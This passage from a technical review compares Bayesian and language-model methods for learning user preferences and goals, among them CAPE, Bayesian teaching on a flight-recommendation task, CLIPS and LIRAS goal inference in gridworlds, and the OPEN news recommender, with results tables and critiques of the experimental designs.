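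Scoring candidate questions this way takes many language-model calls for every question asked. In WebShop, eight candidate questions and ten products can require 80 judgements before the customer sees anything. One alternative is to train the language model to ask informative questions directly. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses information gain as the training reward, and reports that the skill carried over to unseen domains and to a different kind of information-gathering task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that asks the question with the highest expected information gain. When one of its puzzle tasks was left out of training, the paper did not find the kind of transfer that Qiu and colleagues reported for product recommendation after fine-tuning. It is therefore unclear whether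 a shop could use such a model without first training it on the shop's own products.

### Learning which preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, which begins with complete preference profiles from past users, whereas the programs described so far begin without any data about other people. CAPE is meant to find out how someone wants an answer explained. A physiotherapist asking about back pain might want anatomical detail, while a patient might want plain advice. CAPE covers 15 such criteria for each task, including tone, humour and the use of examples, but a typical user cares about only two to four.

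For each criterion, CAPE fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts a user's score from that user's scores on the other 14 criteria. Each of those 14 provides two inputs, whether the user has given a score and what the score was. With the intercept, each regression has 29 weights, and there are about 12,000 weights altogether. When a new user answers a question, CAPE uses the regressions to update its predictions for every criterion it has not asked about.

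In one example, CAPE first asks two users how much they want a conversational tone. One rates it 5 out of 5, and CAPE next asks about humour, which past users who liked a conversational tone also tended to like. The other rates it 1, and CAPE next asks about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE passes the user's predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

CAPE is much closer to a parametric learner than the WebShop program is. Designers fix its criteria in advance, and its weights come from data, though the weights describe how preferences are related across people rather than what one person values. Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The first was only prompted to ask informative questions, and the second, CollabLLM, was trained for conversation in general. The third was trained with GRPO, a form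 of reinforcement learning, and rewarded only for how well its final response suited the user. A fourth baseline asked no questions and assigned every user the average preferences of past users.

Language models simulated the users, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The scores in the table are scaled so that a response written without any information about the user gets 0 and one written from the user's full profile gets 100.

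| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted LM | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE did best on all four datasets, averaging 80.8 compared with 68.5 for GRPO. Bose and colleagues found that to match CAPE, GRPO needed about 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics and 7 times as many in medicine. On the other two datasets, GRPO scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

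The fourth row of the table makes these ratios less impressive. Using the average user's preferences and asking no questions beats GRPO with five questions on three of the four datasets. CAPE starts with that kind of information, so a large part of its saving in questions comes from what it has before the conversation begins.

Bose and colleagues attribute GRPO's weakness to its reward. There are 360,360 ordered ways to ask five of 15 questions, and a single score at the end of a conversation is not enough to identify which question helped. The trained model often settled on a fixed sequence of questions. In mathematics it never changed its next question in response to an answer, and in one medical task it opened with the same three questions for eight users with different preferences. CAPE changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases where two users answered differently. But adapting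 is not enough, since CollabLLM adapted more often than CAPE in mathematics (44% against 39%) and still scored only 26.4.

### The selection rule and the data

CAPE averaged about 55 points more than the prompted language model. The average-user baseline accounts for 50 of those points, which come from data on past users that the prompted model did not have. The remaining 5 come from CAPE's questions and what it infers from the answers.

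To separate those two, Bose and colleagues replaced the selection rule with a random choice among the 15 criteria. On the judge's original scale of up to 5 points, random questions scored 0.01 less than the best selection rule on every dataset, which is within the usual variation between runs. The advantage is slightly clearer when scores are plotted against the number of questions, where the random version needed six questions to match the selection rule's score after five. Removing the learned links between preferences lowered the score far more, leaving it close to that of the average user however many questions the program asked. Only three of the 15 criteria are relevant, so five random questions find just one of them on average, and the program has to infer most of the profile.

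In WebShop, by contrast, the whole gain came from the selection rule, because the three methods were otherwise identical. The same is true of the 20 Questions results for programs that used the same checked hypotheses. PEBOL falls in between. It had no data on past users, its selection rules gave similar results, and some of its advantage probably came from its explicit beliefs and list of previous aspects.

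The design of the experiments explains part of this difference. A language model can write a question that divides ten products five and five or one that eliminates a single product, so choosing well matters a lot. It matters less for CAPE, because its questions come from a short fixed list and any useful answer also gives information about linked preferences. WebShop's targets were also random, so data about earlier customers could not help. In a real shop, some products are more popular than others. If one of the ten accounted for half of all sales, recommending it without asking anything would be right half the time, which is more often than was possible with two perfect questions in the experiment.

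A fairer test would give the language model the same data as CAPE by putting the average user's preferences in its prompt. Bose and colleagues did not try this, and their prompt for the final response told the model to use neutral defaults for anything the user had not discussed. With the averages as defaults, even the small Llama model might have come close to 75 before asking its first question, leaving CAPE a much smaller lead. Austin and colleagues likewise suggest basing PEBOL's starting beliefs on other users' histories, which would show how much a good selection rule still adds when those beliefs are more accurate.

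## Learning from a user's choices in flight, hotel and product recommendation

An assistant can also learn from a user's choices, without asking questions. Qiu and colleagues (preprint 2025; *Nature Communications* 2026) built their flight-booking task to measure how well language models do this. The task is small enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so the researchers could measure how far a language model falls short of the best use of the same evidence.

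### Three flights a round

In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The simulated user then says which flight it prefers. After every round, Qiu and colleagues test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving feedback. Random guessing would score 33%.

A simulated user is a vector θ of four weights, one for each feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. Excluding the user whose weights are all zero leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users. Each user always picks the flight x with the highest θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is the flight's features, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

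The Bayesian learner starts with all 624 users equally likely. Its update is simpler than one based on the Bradley–Terry model, because it assumes that users never make mistakes. It removes every user who would have picked a different flight. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest under those averages.

For example, suppose flights had only a price and a duration, which would give 24 possible users. Flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8, flight B has a price of 0.6 and a duration of 0.3, and the user picks A. Twelve of the 24 possible users would choose A. Their average weight is −0.29 on price and 0.54 on duration, so the learner infers that this user somewhat prefers low prices and more strongly prefers long flights. Most people would guess that the user put up with a long flight to save money. The learner's inference is correct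 in the simulation because as many simulated users like long flights as dislike them.

Five choices usually leave some doubt about a user's preferences, because they have at most 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes and the 624 users have 544 different sets of preferences (the other 80 users have weights that are double another user's, so their preferences are the same). The Bayesian learner became almost perfect when the flights were chosen to reveal as much as possible, and reached 81% with random flights.

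Qiu and colleagues treat this 81% as the best score any system could achieve, but the true limit may be slightly higher. The learner averages the weights of the users it still considers possible, which maximises the user's expected utility but not always the number of correct predictions. Suppose five equally likely users remain and two flights differ only in price. Three of the users have a weight of −0.5 on price and two have a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.1, so the learner recommends the more expensive flight, although three of the five would take the cheaper one.

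### Accuracy after one choice and after five

| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |

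The three smallest models scored only slightly above chance and barely improved after four more choices. Larger models did better. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than half of the Bayesian learner's 23, but only reached the accuracy the Bayesian learner had after one choice.

The human scores come from 720 online participants, each of whom assisted one of 48 simulated users. These scores are not strictly comparable with the others, because they are based on participants' recommendations during the five rounds rather than on answers for 100 new sets. Participants also made their last recommendation before seeing the user's fifth choice. After every round, they rated what they thought the user wanted. When Qiu and colleagues applied the scoring formula to those ratings on the 100 new sets, accuracy was 45%.

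People and language models seem to have relied on ordinary assumptions about travellers. One simulated user cared about departure time and duration but not price, yet many participants recommended the cheapest flight. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that language models also often recommend the cheapest flight. This is a poor strategy here because 250 of the 624 simulated users prefer expensive flights.

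### Remedies that did not help

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve Gemma 2 9B's score without further training. Its final accuracy was 37% in the original set-up.

- Prompting it to reason step by step gave 39%.
- Replacing "2 hr 30 min" and "$370" with the numbers that the Bayesian learner receives gave 36%.
- Extending the conversation from five rounds to 30 gave 37%.
- Showing it only transcripts in which the assistant had recommended the right flight gave 36%.

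The detailed tests covered only this small model, so step-by-step reasoning or a longer history might help a larger one. The tests also don't show how newer models trained to reason in words would do.

Another experiment separated the belief update from the prediction. The researchers had each language model assign probabilities to ratings of the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then used the Bayesian learner's formula to turn these probabilities into a recommendation. This hybrid method reached 48% with Gemma 2 9B, 11 points higher than the model's own recommendations. Llama 3 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained between 6 and 9 points, while Qwen 2.5 7B lost 3. Most of these models therefore had some information about the user that they did not use when recommending a flight.

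Gemma still picked the right flight only 38% of the time when it was given the exact Bayesian learner's beliefs in words after each round and did not have to infer anything. When the researchers then had it state the user's preferences and applied the formula to its answers, accuracy was 62%. The formula needs only the average weight for each feature, which Gemma had just received, so accuracy probably fell short of 81% because Gemma did not repeat the beliefs accurately. Correcting Gemma's belief updates alone would therefore not have produced good recommendations.

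### Letting the assistant ask about flights

Later work gave language models more help on a version of the task with eight features. In Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the assistant sees five past choices and may ask questions before predicting the next one. The language models include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. A program decides whether a question is worth the user's time. It calculates

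VoI(q) = E_y[V(b_y)] − V(b),

where V(b) is the expected utility of the best recommendation under the current belief b, and b_y is the belief after answer y. The assistant asks the question with the highest value of information if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose a user is equally likely to care only about price or only about speed, and the right flight has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0.2. Recommending either flight now has an expected utility of 0.6. Learning which the user cares about would raise it to 1, so asking is worth 0.4. If one flight were both the cheapest and the fastest, asking would be worth nothing because the recommendation would be the same either way, but the expected information gain would still be 1 bit.

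The language model supplies the beliefs and re-estimates them after each imagined answer, without a fixed choice model. Across flights, online shopping and two guessing games, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives were language-model assistants that used other methods to decide when to stop asking questions. The comparison did not include an exact Bayesian learner, so it does not show how much of the earlier gap newer models have closed.

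### Training on a Bayesian learner's guesses

Prompting had failed, so Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on example conversations. They generated 6,240 conversations, ten for each of the 624 users, and produced two versions of the assistant's side. In "oracle teaching", the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. In "Bayesian teaching", it recommends whatever the exact Bayesian learner would, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

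Bayesian teaching worked better than oracle teaching, even though its training data included wrong guesses. After five choices, Gemma 2 9B reached 76% accuracy with Bayesian teaching and 61% with oracle teaching. The Bayesian-taught model also agreed with the exact learner's recommendations about 80% of the time.

A likely reason is that the correct answer depends on the user's preferences, which are hidden from the model. If 12 users fit the choices so far, and eight would pick one flight next while four would pick another, oracle teaching pairs the same evidence with different answers. The Bayesian learner always gives the same recommendation for the same evidence. With unlimited examples, a model trained on correct answers should also learn which flight is more likely to be chosen, since the eight-to-four split would appear in its training data. But lack of data may not fully explain the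 difference, because Qiu and colleagues report that training on more examples brought no significant improvement.

They tested two other explanations on Gemma. The first was that wrong answers of any kind help by preventing the model from memorising its training examples. They replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones, to roughly match the Bayesian learner's error rate, and final accuracy was only 45%. The second was that the Bayesian teacher benefits from knowing that all 624 users are equally common. Teachers with a wrong prior produced somewhat lower accuracy, but still higher than the oracle did. Final accuracy was 71% with a teacher that started from Gemma's own assumptions about travellers and 66% with one that started from the opposite assumptions.

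The choice of training data also mattered. Training Gemma on the Bayesian learner's beliefs without its recommendations raised accuracy to 79% when the formula made the prediction, but only to 55% when Gemma recommended flights itself. Training on both brought the two scores to 79% and 78%, close to the Bayesian learner's 81%.

The test conversations used new flights but the same 624 users as the training data. The flight scores therefore don't show that the model could learn the preferences of a kind of user absent from its training data.

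### From flights to hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues tested the same trained models on two tasks not in the training data. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance, price, rating and amenities as features. The shopping task uses real product descriptions from WebShop. Its simulated users want things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and a program scores products by matching text in their descriptions. The table gives accuracy after five choices.

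| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, oracle teaching | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian teaching | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, oracle teaching | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian teaching | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 37% | 36% | 43% |
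| Qwen 2.5 7B, oracle teaching | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian teaching | 68% | 59% | 69% |
| Exact Bayesian learner | 81% | 81% | not available |

Bayesian teaching on flights helped with both new tasks, but the skill transferred only partly. Gemma trailed the exact learner by 5 points on flights and 15 on hotels, although the two tasks differ mainly in their feature names. For a company that already has a suitable list of hotel features, the exact learner would be more accurate and much cheaper to run.

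The shopping task has no exact Bayesian learner, so the comparison is only between language models. Models without extra training did learn from users' choices in this task. Gemma's score rose from 46% after one choice to 54% after five, and Llama's rose from 50% to 59%. This suggests that part of their difficulty with flights was specific to weighing numbers against each other. In shopping, a preference can show up in the wording of the product descriptions, as when a user keeps picking shirts described as machine washable.

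For comparison, Qiu and colleagues also trained the models directly on shopping conversations, and these models reached 81% to 84%. After a single choice they already scored 72% to 76%, at least as high as the flight-trained models scored after five. Much of the gain from direct training therefore seems to come from knowledge of the products or the text-matching rule, rather than a better way of learning from choices. The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was less consistent here, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant.

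### Do the trained models act on their beliefs?

A model could imitate the exact Bayesian learner's recommendations without having similar beliefs about the user. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in the same trained models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the Bayesian learner's beliefs from the numbers inside the network. They then entered the decoded beliefs into that learner's scoring formula and compared the resulting recommendations with the model's own.

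| Gemma 2 9B trained by | Model's own recommendation agrees with exact learner | Recommendation from decoded beliefs agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teaching | 84% | 86% |
| Oracle teaching | 69% | 78% |

After Bayesian teaching, the model recommended flights almost as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, so most of its remaining disagreement with the exact learner came from those beliefs. After oracle teaching, the model had worse beliefs and used them less.

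To test whether the decoded beliefs affect the recommendation, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of the network's internal state with a typical state for, say, a user who strongly prefers short flights. They then measured how often the model matched the exact learner in changing or keeping its recommendation. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77%, while the oracle-taught model stayed close to 50%, the score a model would get if it never changed its recommendation.

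The researchers also restricted which parts of the conversation the network could use. Accuracy fell from 84% to 68% when the network could combine information from all the earlier rounds only at the end, and to 56% when it had to pass information from one round to the next. The model therefore seems to rely more on processing the whole transcript again than on updating a posterior over the user's preferences after each round.

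Llama's results were much like Gemma's, though overwriting beliefs had a smaller effect. With Qwen, overwriting beliefs had almost no effect. Using Qwen's decoded beliefs in the formula added 7 points after Bayesian teaching and 6 after oracle teaching. The Bayesian-taught version of Qwen thus had better beliefs than the oracle-taught version but did not use them better.

The follow-up also reports how confident the models were. The Bayesian-taught Gemma gave its recommended flight an average probability of 0.74, close to its 76% accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' test. The oracle-taught version was nearly as confident, at 0.72, but was right only 61% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from slightly different tests.

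### When users make mistakes

The exact learner has a large built-in advantage in the flight task. The simulated users' weights come from exactly the 624 sets it considers, in the proportions it assumes, and the users never make a choice that contradicts their weights. The theorem that makes the Bayesian learner an upper bound requires all of these conditions.

If a user chooses the wrong flight even once, the learner permanently rules out the true user. With a 10% chance of a mistake in each round, this happens to 41% of users within five rounds. The harm is limited when users with similar weights remain, but it grows with more mistakes. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that the exact learner's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. If the choices rule out every user, the learner's formula has no answer.

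Qiu and colleagues found that the Bayesian-taught Gemma was more accurate than the exact learner, a symbolic model, when between 10% and 60% of choices were mistakes. They conclude that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the exact learner assumed that users never make mistakes. The study did not test a learner that allows for mistakes, such as one using the Bradley–Terry model extended to three options.

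### Real travellers

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated their own preferences on the four features from 1 to 5, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The researchers told participants to choose in line with their ratings, but the ratings predicted only 60% of their choices.

Some people may have chosen carelessly, and others may have had preferences that the formula cannot represent. No weight on departure time suits a traveller who wants to leave around midday, because any nonzero weight favours either the earliest or the latest flight. The formula also cannot represent a traveller who would accept one stop but never two. The 60% figure does not separate this misspecification from simple mistakes.

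The models without extra training did surprisingly well with these participants. Gemma scored about 60%, as high as the score for the participants' own ratings, compared with 37% for the simulated users. The simulated users' unusual preferences explain much of that difference. Of the 624 simulated users, 490 want at least one of a higher price, a longer flight or more stops, while most participants said they preferred cheap flights. Gemma's accuracy for simulated users rose to about 60% when Qiu and colleagues kept only those whose weights matched a participant's.

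Without extra training, the models also did not improve as participants made more choices, so odd tastes do not explain the failure to learn. When the researchers tested them on new flights and took the participants' ratings as the correct preferences, Gemma became less accurate over the rounds. The Bayesian-taught models improved and consistently outperformed the oracle-taught ones. They clearly outperformed the models without extra training only in some model families, because a good guess about the typical traveller was already hard to beat.

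The exact learner also improved, but Qiu and colleagues report that the Bayesian-taught models overtook it in predicting people's choices. The exact learner was at a disadvantage because it assumed that people never make mistakes and initially treated them as equally likely to want an expensive flight or a cheap one. A designer could easily correct both assumptions. Arcanjo and colleagues' Bayesian learner made neither, and a language model predicting directly never significantly beat it.

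Every method did better for the 40% of participants whose ratings predicted at least four of their five choices, and the Bayesian-taught Gemma's lead over the untrained version grew. A fairer comparison for the remaining 60% would give the exact learner a model of noisy choice and a prior fitted to other participants' ratings. The learner would also need features that represent preferences such as a midday departure.

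## Inferring goals from actions and instructions in gridworlds

In the flight task, a user chooses between finished options, whereas someone working through a maze or laying a table provides evidence of their goal at every step. Inverse planning uses this evidence to infer the goal. For each goal on a list, a program works out how someone with that goal would act, then raises the probability of the goals that fit the moves so far. Researchers often test the method in gridworlds, which are maps made of square cells, because a program can quickly plan a route to every goal.

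The program assumes that people usually take efficient actions but sometimes make mistakes. In the standard model, the probability that someone with goal g takes action a in state s is

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · Q_g(s, a)),

where Q_g(s, a) is the cost of taking the action and then continuing to the goal. A higher β means that the person chooses the cheapest action more consistently. With two possible actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with costs in place of scores. Inverse planning is therefore close to parametric preference learning, except that the unknown is a goal, and a planner calculates what each action is worth.

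Suppose a person and a robot share a maze with three gems, each behind a locked door. The green and blue gems are to the east and the yellow one is to the west. The person takes two steps east. For simplicity, assume that the person can only move east or west, that each step reduces their reward by 1, and that β is 1. For someone who wants an eastern gem, a step west reduces the total reward by 2 more than a step east, because they would have to walk back. The probability of stepping east is then σ(2) = 0.88, compared with 0.12 for someone who wants the yellow gem. If the gems start out equally likely, then after two steps east the green and blue gems each have a probability of 49.5% and the yellow gem has 1%.

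### The probability of a sentence

The person now asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" As in the first version of GOOD, a language model can estimate the probability of this sentence. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues combined such estimates with inverse planning in a system called CLIPS (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024). CLIPS assumes the person has in mind a plan for both partners and mentions part of it.

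1. For each goal, the program plans what the person and the robot should do together.
2. It keeps the actions that people are likely to mention, such as passing a key or unlocking a door, and combines up to three of them into possible commands.
3. A language model receives examples of commands paired with sentences. It then gives the probability that someone with each command in mind would say the actual sentence.
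4. The program averages these probabilities over the commands that fit the plan, and multiplies the goal's probability by the result.

In the example, suppose the green and yellow gems are behind red doors and the blue gem is behind a blue door. Suppose also that the sentence has a probability of 0.01 if the plan needs a red key and 0.0001 if it doesn't. Both numbers are small because people can phrase a request in many ways, but only their ratio affects the inference.

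| Gem | Probability of the moves | Probability of the sentence | Posterior, moves only | Posterior, sentence only | Posterior, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (east, red door) | 0.78 | 0.01 | 49.5% | 49.8% | 97% |
| Blue (east, blue door) | 0.78 | 0.0001 | 49.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Yellow (west, red door) | 0.014 | 0.01 | 1% | 49.8% | 2% |

Given only the moves, the green and blue gems are equally likely to be the goal. Given only the sentence, green and yellow are equally likely, so the two together identify green. If the maze contains several red keys, the robot can also use the plan for the green gem to determine which key to bring.

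### Acting while the goal is uncertain

An assistive robot must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. If it has stood still so far and counts that as evidence, it will favour goals for which the person needs no help. CLIPS therefore infers the goal from the person's actions and words, but not from the robot's own actions.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain plausible. In one test maze, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigns the blue gem a higher probability of being the goal than the green one, but it opens the door that leads to both. A variant that sampled one goal according to its probability and pursued only that goal opened the other door 66% of the time.

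### Results in mazes and households

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game, and 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Each maze had four gems, all equally likely at the start to be the goal, and the person gave one instruction. Each household problem had 6 or 12 possible goals, such as the ingredients for a particular salad or a table set for three, and some problems included two instructions.

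The experiments compared CLIPS with versions that ignored either the moves or the instruction. They also compared it with a literal listener, which used a language model to work out which command the person had given, without considering why they gave it. The "efficient" literal listener carried out the command in the most efficient way, while the "naive" one picked at random among the keys or doors that matched. The maze experiments also tested GPT-4V, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

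The maze results are below. Precision is the share of the keys or doors the robot chose that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that it chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| Method, mazes | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 55% | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| Moves only | 31% | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
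| Literal listener, efficient | – | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| Literal listener, naive | – | 58% | 47% | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | 37% | – |
| Human raters | 67% | 83% | 85% | – |

No method could have reached 100% in the first column, because some problems fit several gems equally well. GPT-4V's 29% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The alternatives to CLIPS also required 18% to 58% more effort from the person.

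In the household problems CLIPS had a similar lead.

| Method, households | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 63% | 87% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 37% | 59% | 96% | 1.33 |
| Moves only | 25% | 61% | 84% | 1.30 |
| Literal listener | – | 64% | 70% | 1.48 |

The human scores come from 100 online participants in the United States, who each judged 15 maze problems. They marked every gem that seemed likely to be the person's goal, then chose which keys or doors the robot should deal with. CLIPS's goal inferences had a correlation of 0.93 with the participants' average answers, and its choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96. GPT-4V's correlations were 0.10 and 0.11.

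These participants only observed, though. A program played the person the robot was helping, and it followed an efficient plan whenever the robot cooperated. The researchers also wrote the instructions, drawing on how people had communicated in exploratory studies, so real requests could fit CLIPS's model of speech less well.

### When the robot keeps watching

The weak results for moves alone depend heavily on when the robot stopped learning. In the main test, CLIPS and its two reduced versions stopped updating their beliefs after the person's last instruction, so that they had the same evidence as the human raters. A real robot could keep watching, and when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed this, the moves-only version's precision in the mazes rose from 43% to 88%. Its plans there went from 68% longer than those of the original CLIPS to 15% longer. In the household problems, its plans were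 only 3% longer.

Continuing to learn raised CLIPS's precision in the mazes from 97% to 100%, but it made the household plans 12% longer on average, mainly because in one run the robot and the simulated person got stuck responding to each other. The instruction therefore helped mainly by giving the robot information early. The person's later moves would have provided much of the same information, but by then the robot would have missed some chances to help.

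Inverse planning can also go wrong when a person plans badly. In one maze, the person's moves were inefficient for the gem they wanted, and CLIPS confidently helped with the wrong goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) studies a more extreme case, where a player uses up all the keys and can no longer reach the desired gem. Because no plan can reach that gem, the standard formula gives the true goal a probability of zero. The paper instead models players who sometimes plan as if the doors weren't there, which makes this mistake possible.

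### What GPT-4V had to work out

GPT-4V had the added difficulty of interpreting a picture of the maze, while CLIPS received an exact symbolic description, including every wall, key and door. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of the animation that the human raters watched, and often misread it. In some answers it referred to objects that didn't exist or failed to notice which gems were behind which doors. Its low score therefore reflects errors in reading the image as well as errors in inference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description.

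A later paper from an overlapping group, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), tests this idea by having a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write the symbolic description. In the paper's system, LIRAS, Gemini translates the written rules into code, lists the candidate goals and identifies the object in each cell of the picture. A Bayesian program then performs inverse planning. In a reduced version, Gemini wrote the same description but also estimated each goal's probability, without the Bayesian program.

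The table compares both versions with three language models that reasoned step by step from the pictures and rules. The mazes came in five variants, some with unusual rules. The scores are correlations with human judgments of the player's goal, and the last row shows how well one half of the human raters agreed with the other.

| | One key per door | Two keys per door | Reusable keys | Keys open other colours | Two players |
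|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| o3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LIRAS without Bayesian inference | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| LIRAS | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Human raters, half against half | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The symbolic description helped Gemini in four of the five variants, most of all with two players, where its correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Adding the Bayesian program helped in all five, so poor vision explained only part of Gemini's poor performance.

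o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, performed very differently from GPT-4V. It was about level with LIRAS on every variant except the one with reusable keys. In one of those mazes, a single key could open both doors on the way to gem A, so people considered gems A and B almost equally likely, but o3 still favoured B. In an older experiment about an astronaut crossing rough terrain, o3's estimates of how much the astronaut valued each package correlated with people's at 0.33, compared with 0.87 for LIRAS, although o3 was just as good as LIRAS at estimating how hard each terrain was to cross.

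GPT-4V's failure is therefore a poor guide to what later language models can do in these mazes. However, the LIRAS experiments differ from the CLIPS test in more than the model. Their language explains the rules of the game, whereas the CLIPS problems depend on ambiguous requests such as "Can you pass me the red key?" The LIRAS experiments also measure agreement with people, who can be wrong. In the CLIPS mazes, human raters gave the true goal less probability than CLIPS did.

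### What the fixed list of goals contributed

GPT-4V's prompt named the same four gems that CLIPS considered as possible goals, so access to the list can't explain the difference between the two systems. CLIPS gained from calculating a plan for every goal and comparing each plan with the evidence.

The closest measure of this benefit is a comparison of two methods that used the instruction and ignored the person's moves. The instruction-only version of CLIPS related the request to the listed goals and their plans, while the literal listener considered only possible commands. In the mazes, instruction-only CLIPS had a precision of 90% and a recall of 83%, compared with 65% and 54% for the efficient literal listener. In the household problems, its recall was higher (96% against 70%) but its precision was slightly lower (59% against 64%). The maze comparison is imperfect because the two methods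 used different language models, and neither comparison separates the effect of the goal list from that of the planner.

The household list also contained useful assumptions about what people want. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" CLIPS has to infer how many to bring. Every goal on the list that includes cutlery has equal numbers of plates, forks and knives, which rules out a table with three plates and two forks. The designers supplied this assumption, though a language model might make it from general knowledge.

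The list of possible goals also always included the true one, by design. Suppose the person in the three-gem example wanted a lamp behind the eastern red door instead. Their moves and request would be the same, so the program would still give the green gem a probability of 97%. Passing the red key would still be the right way to help, because both goals require it. The wrong belief would cause harm only when the two goals required different actions, for example if the robot went on to fetch the gem. The tests of CLIPS don't measure how often this would happen with goals outside the list.

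Listing every goal also becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that their method, which checks every combination of goal, plan and command, would stop working with much larger sets. BALI avoids a fixed list by having a language model propose the goals. In a block-building game based on Minecraft, *AssistanceZero* trains a neural network to predict the block at each position because the set of possible houses is enormous. That study did not compare its assistant with a language model, so it doesn't show which approach would do better at that scale.

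## Separating question choice from prediction in news recommendation

PEBOL differed from the methods it was compared with in several parts at once, whereas Handa and colleagues tested their hybrid method, OPEN, by replacing some of its parts one at a time. They used human participants and the news task from GATE, the study in which GPT-4 interviewed people about their reading. GPT-4 also handled all the language tasks in their study.

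### How OPEN learns a reader's tastes

1. GPT-4 lists ten topics that could affect which articles people choose, and ranks them from most to least likely to interest readers. The list included politics and current affairs, sports and recreation, and food and cooking.
2. The program draws a set of imaginary readers, called personas, each with its own random weight on every topic.
3. A question offers two kinds of article, each combining two of the ten topics. The program calculates the expected information gain of every possible question and picks the highest.
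4. GPT-4 puts the question into words and invents a headline and a one-sentence summary for each option.
5. After the reader chooses, the program weights each persona by the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice. It then fits a normal distribution to the weighted personas and draws new ones from it.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 rates both on the ten topics, and the program averages the Bradley–Terry forecast over the personas.

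Ten topics make 45 two-topic articles, which can be paired into 990 questions, few enough for the program to score them all. In 360 of these questions, the two articles share a topic that cancels out, so the reader is in effect comparing the other two topics.

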